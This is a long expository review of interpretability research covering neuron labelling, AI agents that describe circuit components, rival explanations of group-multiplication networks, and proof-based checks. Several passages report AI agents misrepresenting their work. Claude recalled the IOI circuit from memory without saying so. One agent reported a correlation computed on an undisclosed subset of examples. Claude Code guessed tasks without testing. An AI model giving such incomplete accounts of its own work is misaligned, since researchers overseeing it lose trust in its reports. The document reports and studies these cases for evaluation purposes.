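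Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result concerns what a neuron contributes on a given occasion, so it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron that contributes one concept at a time can still fire for reasons that a reader would struggle to connect.

It also leaves room for argument about what counts as a concept, since "John" can mean the apostle or the password cracker. One label is enough to explain how the model produced the word, but the "John" neuron alone doesn't show whether the model is dealing with computer security.

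Shone and Dunlap supported their reading by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. So a single neuron's label, even a correct one, rarely explains how a model recalls a fact.

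A companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), uses such labels for practical tasks. It selects neurons by their top passages, descriptions and J-lens readings, without training anything, and uses them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. A label that helps someone choose the right neuron for a task has passed a practical test, which agreement about the label's meaning cannot replace.

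### How easily a reader finds a connection

Cammarata's 90% and the 1% from Shone and Dunlap both depend on judging whether things are related. Some unrelated pairs will look related to a willing judge, and a simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let u be the true share of cases in which a neuron combines unrelated concepts, and let b be the probability that a judge finds a connection anyway. The share the judge reports as unrelated is then

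reported share = u × (1 − b)

If b is 0, a reported share of 1% is correct. If b is 0.5, the true share is 2%, and if b is 0.9, it is 10%. Only a true share of 10% would make much difference to the argument.

Researchers can estimate b by taking one concept from each of two randomly chosen neurons and mixing these false pairs in with the real ones. If the judge doesn't know which pairs are false, the share of false pairs they call related shows how often a connection turns up by chance. A random network provides the same kind of baseline for an explanation's score. The false pairs would also help when a strict judge calls many real pairs unrelated, since that judge may be bad at noticing connections, as the readers of 4e:55 seem to have been.

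The old and new figures are hard to compare because the models, tools and standards all changed at once. The annotator in the study by Bricken and colleagues rated neurons from a one-layer model blind, while Cammarata's group audited a modern model with better tools and a theory about what they would find. Applying the 2023 rubric, with a blinded annotator, to neurons from Qwen3-32B would show how much of the improvement remains under the same standard. Giving the 2026 tools to someone studying the original one-layer model would show how much the first annotator missed.

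### Objections to the return to neurons

Several researchers think Cammarata's essay claims too much. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings, and worried that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view.

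Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Labelling a neuron is much easier than explaining how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together to produce an answer. Cammarata says that some people have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

This is a serious gap because models use many neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) repeated Tigges and colleagues' switching-off experiment on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

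| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons involved in predicting a single token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. If 2% to 4% of the largest model's neurons were unreadable, as in Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, about 5,700 to 11,400 unexplained neurons would be involved in predicting a single token.

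inneratom-ai also question how far the sparsity result generalises. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied is a mixture of experts, which means that a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. One sub-network is always on, and the original experiment left it untouched. Counting it raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if the experimenter ranks all the neurons together.

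The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert that mostly receives text about cooking will have top examples about cooking, whatever it computes. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens into groups with an ordinary clustering program made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The critics haven't repeated this check on the model from the Goodfire study, and they note that its router depends much less on which token it receives, so the effect there may be smaller.

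*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a broader doubt about the choice of text. People want to interpret models largely so that they can anticipate behaviour in untried situations. A description that predicts activations on familiar text may fail on a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, on nonsense strings, or on a task whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. An average rise in loss of 2.9% could likewise hide a large rise on unusual text. testingthewaters suggests, as a minimum standard, that an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

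This objection applies more to the detection and simulation results than to the record-breaking text, because the model wrote that text from the description instead of finding it in a corpus. It doesn't undermine the rereading of 4e:55, where the new explanation covers inputs that the old one couldn't. But a neuron whose explanation scores well on one body of text may still have a different meaning on another, as with the BERT neurons. No one outside Goodfire has confirmed the 90% estimate yet, though the inneratom-ai group announced in November 2026 that it would test the figure with its own labelling study.

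## Human experts and an AI agent describing the same circuits

Disputes about what a neuron means are hard to settle because nobody has a list of correct answers. For a few circuits, researchers have published a description of every component, which might serve as such a list. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that describes circuit components and compared its descriptions with the published ones for six circuits. They then examined whether this comparison was a fair test.

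### Six circuits and their published labels

The best-known of the six circuits performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this using 26 attention heads in seven classes.

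An attention head copies mostly from the earlier positions to which it gives the highest weights. Researchers number heads by layer and then position within the layer, as in "head 9.9". In the published account, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) use this information to steer later heads away from "John". "Name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the end of the sentence. A few "negative name movers" lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to prevent overconfident errors. Wang and colleagues tested the explanation in three ways and acknowledged that the results also pointed to gaps in their understanding.

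Haklay and colleagues used 18 of these heads, along with components from five other circuits. (An MLP is the part of a layer that contains its neurons.)

| Task | What the model has to do | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | name the recipient | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | give a war that began in 1732 a later end year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
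| Acronyms | finish "CE" for "Chief Executive Officer" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | give the colour of one object from a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | say which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

### How the agent worked

The agent didn't have to find the circuits. Haklay and colleagues gave it 20 prompts for each task and the list of components, and the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, studied the components one at a time. It had four tools:

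- The logit lens translates a component's output into the words it promotes.
- Activation patching tests whether a component affects the model's answer.
- Attention patterns show which earlier tokens a head attends to.
- Token positions number the tokens in a prompt, so that the agent can point the other tools at the right one.

In each round, the agent analysed the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and designed experiments to choose between them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, and made 6,382 calls in total. Claude then grouped the components using only the finished descriptions and the evidence summarised in them.

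In one run, the agent studied head 9.9, a name mover. At the final "to", the head gave 81% to 87% of its attention to the person who wasn't doing the giving. The agent considered whether the head responded only to giving, or just attended to words near the start of the sentence. It tested this by writing prompts about talking and listening, swapping the order of the names and adding a third person. It concluded that the head finds the human recipient of an action and doesn't work for companies. This conclusion is narrower than the published description. The agent also wrote that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", although none of its experiments had tested that.

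People still shaped the investigation through the agent's instructions, which required patching and repeatedly directed the agent to check whether a component carried meaning or position. That distinction is central to the published account of the entity-tracking circuit, so the agent had been told what to look for before it ran its first experiment.

### Three measures of agreement

A judge model, GPT-5, read each of the agent's descriptions and chose the published description that matched it best. Component functionality accuracy is the share of components for which the judge chose the correct description.

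Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the agent's groups. The judge matches the description of a whole group to a published one, and the score for that group is the share of its members that belong there. With m groups,

accuracy = (1/m) Σⱼ (members of group j that fit the match / size of group j)

Component assignment accuracy is the share of components that fall in matching groups after the agent's groups are paired with the published ones to maximize their overlap. It does not use the descriptions.

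For example, suppose the agent groups one negative name mover (10.7) with the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), leaves the other negative name mover (11.10) on its own, and describes both groups correctly. The groups score 3/4 and 1, so cluster functionality accuracy is 0.875. Component assignment accuracy is 4/5, or 0.8. If the agent had described both groups as name movers, cluster functionality accuracy would have fallen to 0.375, but component assignment accuracy would have stayed at 0.8.

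Haklay and colleagues also tested a single-pass baseline, similar to the usual way of explaining neurons. Claude wrote its description from a fixed set of results from the same tools, without running its own experiments. The agent and the baseline both did fairly well, though neither consistently matched the human analyses. Overall, the agent did no better than the baseline.

Some of the agreement may have been easy to achieve. In the greater-than circuit, all eight heads belong to one published group and all four MLPs to the other. A program that sorted components by type alone would get a perfect assignment score.

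Parkhamchuk and Payne found a similar tie when they gave an agent tools for explaining SAE latents. On 27 latents, the agent's explanations averaged 81.6% and those from a single-pass method averaged 83.8%. Explanations by human experts, who could also run experiments, averaged 67.6%. For one latent, the single-pass explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. A human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the scoring model applies careful, qualified explanations poorly. That is plausible, but they judged the human explanations better by criteria they had set themselves, so whether the experts or the agent did better depends on whose standard is used.

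### Doubtful answers in the answer key

When the agent disagreed with a published description, Haklay and colleagues sometimes found that the description was inaccurate. The clearest case is head 2.6 in the Pythia IOI circuit. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had called it a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this behavior. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 texts from the Pile and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

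The original measure helps explain the discrepancy. Tigges and colleagues scored heads by the average attention they gave to the previous token. Suppose a head gives that token 90% of its attention in 42% of cases and 10% in the rest. The average is about 44%, which is high for one token in a long text, even though the head usually gives most of its attention to other tokens. Tigges and colleagues acknowledged that their thresholds for classifying heads from such scores "can be arbitrary".

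The label "previous-token head" could still be partly right, even at 42%. In a long text, a head that attended to tokens at random would rank the previous one first far less often. The label also described the head's role in the IOI task, while the Pile contains many kinds of text. As with BERT's neurons, a description could fit one dataset and not another. But someone who read the label would expect the head to rank the previous token first most of the time.

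The entity-tracking circuit raised doubts about a much larger group. Its prompts list the contents of seven boxes and then ask about one of them, as in "Box F contains the". Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, had labelled one large group "value fetchers", because these heads were supposed to find the right object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested the 40 heads in this group on 500 prompts. These are the results for four of them:

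| Head | Attended most to the right object | Output most strongly promoted a wrong object | Patching raised the right object's probability by at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

A value fetcher should score high in the first column of results and low in the other two. Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the right object more than half the time. The tests also gave conflicting results. Head 15.5 had the best attention score but was among the ten worst on patching, so which heads fit the label depends partly on which test a researcher prefers.

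Some of these failures may be the model's mistakes. Prakash and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B answered only 66% of such prompts correctly, and a value fetcher could well attend to the wrong object when the model answers wrongly. They also labeled heads in groups, based on patching many heads at once. A group could fetch the right object even if many of its heads often don't, and its label would then be misleading when applied to a single head.

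Another of their labels had weaker support from the start. Prakash and colleagues couldn't establish what one group did, so they named its members "structure readers" after the tokens they attend to. An agent that failed to reproduce this label would lose marks for disagreeing with a guess. (Four of the researchers on the 2024 paper, including Prakash, also worked on the 2026 one, so they were partly correcting themselves.)

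### The same answer by different routes

Comparing only final descriptions also leaves out how an interpreter reached them. When studying IOI, the agent tested whether a head handled companies as well as people, using prompts such as "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". The single-pass system couldn't run such tests, but it got the same credit whenever its description matched the published one. Haklay and colleagues regard the agent's ability to revise a hypothesis as an advantage that their three measures don't account for.

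Two agents can identify circuits' tasks equally often while relying on very different evidence. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) compared their own agent, HyVE, which has to test each hypothesis, with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that could choose its own method. Each identified the overall task for about 77% of the 31 circuits. But Claude Code ran a causal test on only 15 of them. For 12 others it relied on observation alone, and for the remaining four it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

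One remedy is to check the research as well as its conclusions. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an evaluator that reads the plan, code and report of an interpretability project and reruns the experiments. They tried it on 30 projects, some by people and some by AI agents. In one, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only a subset of the examples, which readers could not have learned from the report's conclusion.

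The evaluator agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of the checks, compared with about 45% when it couldn't see or run the code. It found 67 of the 87 problems the reviewers found and flagged 51 others, which may include false alarms because Bai and colleagues counted a problem if it appeared in any one of three runs. The reviewers were three of the researchers, and only one of them assessed each project.

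### Circuits the model already knew

An agent can also get the right answer by remembering it. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the IOI circuit, without giving it tools or web access. It listed heads by layer and number, and put 16 of the 18 in the right groups. It left out the two negative name movers and wrongly added two heads to the group that detects repeated names. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, but less accurately, and credited the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

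In its ordinary output, Claude didn't mention that it recognised the task, it mostly avoided the published terms, and its descriptions contained mistakes. Researchers who hadn't asked it directly could easily have concluded that it had worked everything out from the experiments.

Claude said it didn't know the entity-tracking circuit but still guessed a plausible mechanism. Its outline included the last step, in which late heads attend to the right object and copy it. It left out that the circuit passes along the object's position, a finding that had surprised Prakash and colleagues. A guess this broad could still match some of the published descriptions, especially when the judge only has to choose among four.

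### Mixing noise into the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues gradually corrupted their results. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

evidence = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

The evidence is intact when α is 0 and meaningless when α is 1. If Claude were relying only on memory, its descriptions of the IOI heads should have been equally accurate at every value of α.

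The accuracy of both the agent and the single-pass system changed little at lower levels of noise but fell substantially once α passed 0.7. Memory alone therefore can't explain how well they did.

The stable part of the curve is harder to interpret, because Claude may have been filling the gaps from memory or may have recognized the real pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the recipient's name, and shuffling moves that 80% to a random word. With α at 0.6, the name keeps at least 32% and the random word gets at least 48%. On a single prompt, the random word would look more important. But over ten prompts, the name would stand out every time, while the other peak would fall on different words.

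The drop at high noise doesn't rule out that the agent relied partly on memory either. The agent had instructions to base its conclusions only on actual results, so it might have described meaningless evidence faithfully even if it knew the circuit. With clean evidence, that knowledge could have helped it choose the right interpretation.

### Circuits built from known programs

Khan and colleagues avoided the memory problem and the doubtful labels by using circuits with no published explanations. Their benchmark contains 84 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models). Each began as a short program, such as one that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A compiler turned the program into a network, and further training made its weights more realistic while keeping each step of the program in a known component. The researchers could therefore read a component's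 role from the program. They left out two IOI circuits because a model might have memorized them.

HyVE had to give each of 163 components one of five general tags, describe its role in words, and work out what the whole circuit did. Two judge models scored the descriptions, and the lower score counted.

| Model running HyVE | Correct tags | Description score (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Tasks identified without causal tests |
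|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 24% |

Always choosing the most common tag would be right 44% of the time, so the tags are easier than they look. The last column is more informative. Removing the causal tests lowered every model's score, by up to 14 percentage points, so experiments did improve the answers here. Haklay and colleagues may have seen no such benefit because their answer key was unreliable, or because Claude could produce so many of the answers through guessing or memorization. The two studies also used different agents and baselines, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

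The programs provide more reliable reference answers, but the circuits are tiny, averaging about two components each. Khan and colleagues therefore also tried HyVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B that add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's, although Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark. Gemini's descriptions often presented a component that merely correlated with the answer as a cause of it. For this circuit, people again had to write the reference descriptions.

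### Swapping heads instead of comparing descriptions

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human descriptions. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. Each head has two sets of weights that can be exchanged separately. The KQ weights determine where the head attends, and the OV weights determine what it copies from there.

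Let P be the model's next-token probabilities before a swap, Q the probabilities afterwards and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

It is zero if the swap changes nothing. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is then

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where the two terms come from swapping the KQ and OV weights. The researchers measured this for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 prompts per task.

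A silhouette score shows how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its own group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, s is 0.67. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, s is −0.67, which suggests the head is in the wrong group. A grouping's score is the average of s over all heads. The table gives the averages for random groupings with the same group sizes, the published expert groupings, and the two automated systems.

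| Circuit | Random | Expert | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The expert groupings beat the average automated grouping on four circuits and tied with the single-pass system on coloured objects. This counts in favour of human judgement, because the distance calculation doesn't use the published labels, and the experts grouped the heads before this measure existed. A bad grouping could have failed, as the random ones did. In the most striking case, entity tracking, the experts' grouping did far better than the agent's, even though many of the value fetchers don't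 fit their description. The experts seem to have been better at recognising which heads belong together than at saying what each one does.

The support is modest, since even the best expert score is only 0.21 out of 1. It also isn't fully independent, because the experts had used causal interventions on the same heads. The best of the agent's fifteen runs beat the experts on three circuits, but the agent's average was much lower.

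A researcher without expert groupings to compare against could use the silhouette score to choose among runs. This would have worked well on the GPT-2 IOI circuit, where groupings with higher scores also agreed more closely with the experts' groupings (a rank correlation of 0.74). For the same task in Pythia, the correlation was only 0.03.

Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept. Two heads that barely affect the task will look interchangeable whatever they do, because swapping them changes little. Heads with the same job in distant layers may look different, because training fits each one to the information available at its own layer. The score also doesn't measure whether a group's description is right, and it can't be used on a head that is alone in its published group, such as head 2.6, the disputed previous-token head.

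## Two published explanations of the same small network

Explanations of a language model are hard to check because nobody knows its whole mechanism. They should be easier to check in a network small enough for researchers to examine every weight. Two teams published different explanations of such a network, which had learned a task that mathematicians understand completely. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond the simplest case.

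### Shuffling cards

The task comes from group theory. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, and every operation has an inverse that undoes it. For example, three cards in places 1, 2 and 3 can be shuffled in six ways, counting the one that leaves every card where it is, and these shuffles form a group called S₃. The order of the shuffles matters. If we swap the cards in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, the card that started in place 1 ends up in place 3, but if we do the swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in place 2.

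Both teams concentrated on S₅, the 120 shuffles of five cards. The network receives two shuffles, x and y, and has to name the single shuffle, written xy, that has the same effect as y followed by x. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible questions. The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron looks up one number for x and another for y, adds them, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The network's score for a possible answer z is

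score(z) = c(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) × max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

where i runs over the neurons and c(z) is a constant for each answer. A neuron therefore consists of three lists of 120 numbers, l, r and u, and explaining the network means explaining what is in the lists.

### The matrix reading

In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. For three cards, the matrix for swapping places 1 and 2 can have rows (0 1 0), (1 0 0) and (0 0 1). The trace of such a matrix, the sum of its diagonal, equals the number of cards that stay in place, so it is 3 if nothing moves, 1 for a swap and 0 if every card moves.

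Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and gives each possible answer z the score

trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹)

where z⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes z. If z is the right answer, xy and z⁻¹ cancel out and the trace takes its highest value, 3. A wrong answer gets 1 or 0.

In their explanation, the network uses irreducible representations, which can't be broken down into smaller ones. The 3 × 3 matrices are not irreducible, because they all leave the direction (1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves 2 × 2 matrices. The same step for five cards gives 4 × 4 matrices, called the standard representation. The sign representation assigns each shuffle a single number, +1 if it is made of an even number of swaps and −1 otherwise.

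Their evidence came mainly from one S₅ network. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with this approximation reduced the loss by 70%. The same two representations accounted for nearly everything in the lists l and r. The researchers also recovered the matrix ρ(xy) almost perfectly from the hidden neurons' activations. Removing the part of the activations that carried the standard version of this matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random.

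Recovering the matrix ρ(xy) from the hidden activations doesn't show that the neurons multiplied ρ(x) by ρ(y). The scores are weighted sums of the activations, and if they follow the traces, the entries of ρ(xy) are in turn weighted sums of the scores. Anyone could then recover the matrix from the activations, however the network computed the answer.

### The coset reading

Stander and colleagues instead explained the lists using subgroups and cosets. Two of the six shuffles of three cards leave the first card in place. They form a subgroup, because doing one after the other still leaves that card in place. The two shuffles that move the first card to place 2 form a coset of this subgroup, as do the two that move it to place 3.

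A neuron can use cosets without multiplying any matrices. Suppose y takes the first card to place k, and x takes whatever is in place j to place 3. The combined shuffle takes the first card to place 3 exactly when j = k. A neuron that looks up j for x and −k for y will output

max(0, j − k)

which is zero when j = k, but also when j is smaller than k. A second neuron that outputs max(0, k − j) covers that case. Between them, the two neurons are silent only if the first card ends up in place 3. Whenever either is active, it can lower the score of every answer that puts the first card there. With a pair of neurons like this for each of the nine combinations of card and place, the right answer never loses points and every wrong answer does. If y swaps places 1 and 2 and x swaps places 2 and 3, for instance, the right answer loses nothing, while "leave every card where it is" loses 4 points.

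The researchers trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the shuffles of six cards. For each neuron, they searched every subgroup (S₅ has 156) to find the one with the least variation in the neuron's numbers within its cosets. More than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them. Deleting the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

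They also looked for the matrices that the rival account required and found them only for the sign representation, where the matrix is a single number. The output lists u of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups, the average was −0.2%, even though such neurons often belonged to the same matrix representation. This suggests that the network distinguishes cosets rather than representations.

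### Why both readings fitted

The three-card neuron shows how both teams could find what they were looking for. In the matrix for x, the third row has a 1 in column j and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the row's entries by 1, 2 and 3 and adding the results gives j. The neuron's list for x is therefore a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues would expect. It also has the same value for every shuffle in a coset, as Stander and colleagues would expect.

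The scores are just as ambiguous. The trace for xyz⁻¹ is the number of cards that xy and z move to the same place, which equals the number of these cosets that xy and z share. A network that only counts shared cosets will therefore produce scores that follow the traces. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this result and used it to explain the other team's strongest evidence about the scores.

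So more evidence of the same kind could not have settled the dispute. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had correctly identified properties of individual neurons, but neither had explained precisely how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

The link between the two readings is easiest to see in a triangle. The 2 × 2 matrices for three cards are the rotations and reflections that fit an equilateral triangle back onto itself. Each matrix moves corners onto corners, and a coset records where a particular corner goes. For five cards, five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space take the place of the three corners. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron in such a circuit corresponds to a pair of these points, b and b′, together with a direction a that all the neurons share. Apart from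 scaling, its lists are

l(x) = b · ρ(x)a, r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′, u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

The earlier coset reading specifies only which shuffles have equal numbers in a neuron's list, and the matrix reading describes those numbers as weighted sums of matrix entries without giving the weights. The new formulas give the numbers and the weights, as well as how u depends on the other two lists.

They also explain a 2023 finding by Chughtai and colleagues that networks learned the standard representation of S₅ much more often than another representation whose matrices are also 4 × 4. The smallest suitable set of points has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair, so the standard representation requires at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100.

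### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by writing programs that use them to prove how accurate a network is. The simplest way to find a network's accuracy is to try all 14,400 questions, but someone who understands the network shouldn't need to. Each program receives the weights and an explanation, and returns a percentage that the true accuracy cannot fall below. This guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so the program checks the explanation against the weights.

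It first builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, and finds the margin M by which the right answer beats the best wrong one. It then calculates a limit D(x, y) on how much the differences between the real and ideal networks could reduce that margin. The real network must be right whenever

M > D(x, y)

and the proven accuracy is the share of questions for which this holds. Suppose the ideal network puts the right answer 10 points ahead. If the differences could cost it at most 6 points, it still wins. If they could cost it 12, the program can't count the question, even if the network in fact answers it correctly.

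The new explanation treats all the shuffles symmetrically, so its ideal network has the same margin on every question and the program can find M from just one. Across 100 networks trained on S₅, this took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every question. The proven accuracy averaged 50.4% for the new explanation and was 0% on every network for the coset reading. The researchers also could not get a useful bound from the matrix reading, which they say treats the multiplication step as a black box.

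Although the average was 50.4%, the new explanation let the researchers prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and almost nothing for about half. When they inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the direction *a* varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some pairs of points had no neuron. Leaving out both kinds raised the average to 91.7% for the remaining 55 networks. All 100 networks had the properties that the two 2023 papers described, so neither description would have identified the exceptions.

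A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation because whatever the explanation leaves out could not have changed the proven answers. But it supports the explanation only if the program is faster than trying every question, because trying every question gives a perfect bound without any explanation. Even then, a tight bound doesn't prove that the explanation is the only good one.

A loose bound is harder to interpret because the explanation may be false or incomplete, or the program may have assumed a worse case than necessary. The coset program had to assume the worst case for everything the coset reading leaves unspecified, including the actual numbers in the lists. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof is itself an informal step. The 0% therefore shows that the coset reading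 is incomplete as they formalised it, but doesn't refute it. A person still has to decide what an explanation implies before a computer can check it.

### Interventions that any network would pass

The proof study also weakened some of the causal evidence for cosets. Stander and colleagues had altered their networks in ways that should matter if the coset explanation was right, and the results matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that had learned to add hours on a 53-hour clock. The hours form a group under this addition, and because 53 is prime, its only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero. These networks therefore can't be using cosets in the way Stander and colleagues describe. The table shows the average accuracy of 128 networks of each kind.

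| Change to the network | S₅ | 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the lists for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both lists | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one list | 0% | 0% |
| Replace max(0, s) with the absolute value of s | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects went in the same direction in both kinds of network, so these were not severe tests of the coset reading. Stander and colleagues had considered the absolute value result particularly telling because the loss fell, which the matrix reading gave no reason to expect. But the loss also fell on the clock networks, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explain the result for the S₅ circuits without mentioning cosets. The function max(0, s) equals half of s plus half of its absolute value, and the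 half-s terms cancel when the network sums its neurons.

This shows that an intervention can confirm a prediction without supporting the explanation that led to it, and that repeating the intervention on a network in which the explanation can't hold is a good way to check. The direct finding that the S₅ neurons' numbers are nearly constant within cosets still stands.

### Thousands of explanations for four inputs

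The group dispute ended with a better explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests can always identify a single explanation, even with all the evidence available. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. The researchers applied this idea to explanations of networks.

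The network has two hidden layers of three neurons and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they aren't both 1 (NAND). Another is to check separately for each of the two input combinations that make XOR 1.

| Inputs A, B | A OR B | A NAND B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
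|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods give the same answers but have different intermediate steps, so looking inside the network should reveal which one it uses.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible subset of the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, they listed the logical operations consistent with its activations and with the labels of the neurons feeding it. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all (although a diagram in the paper gives 25).

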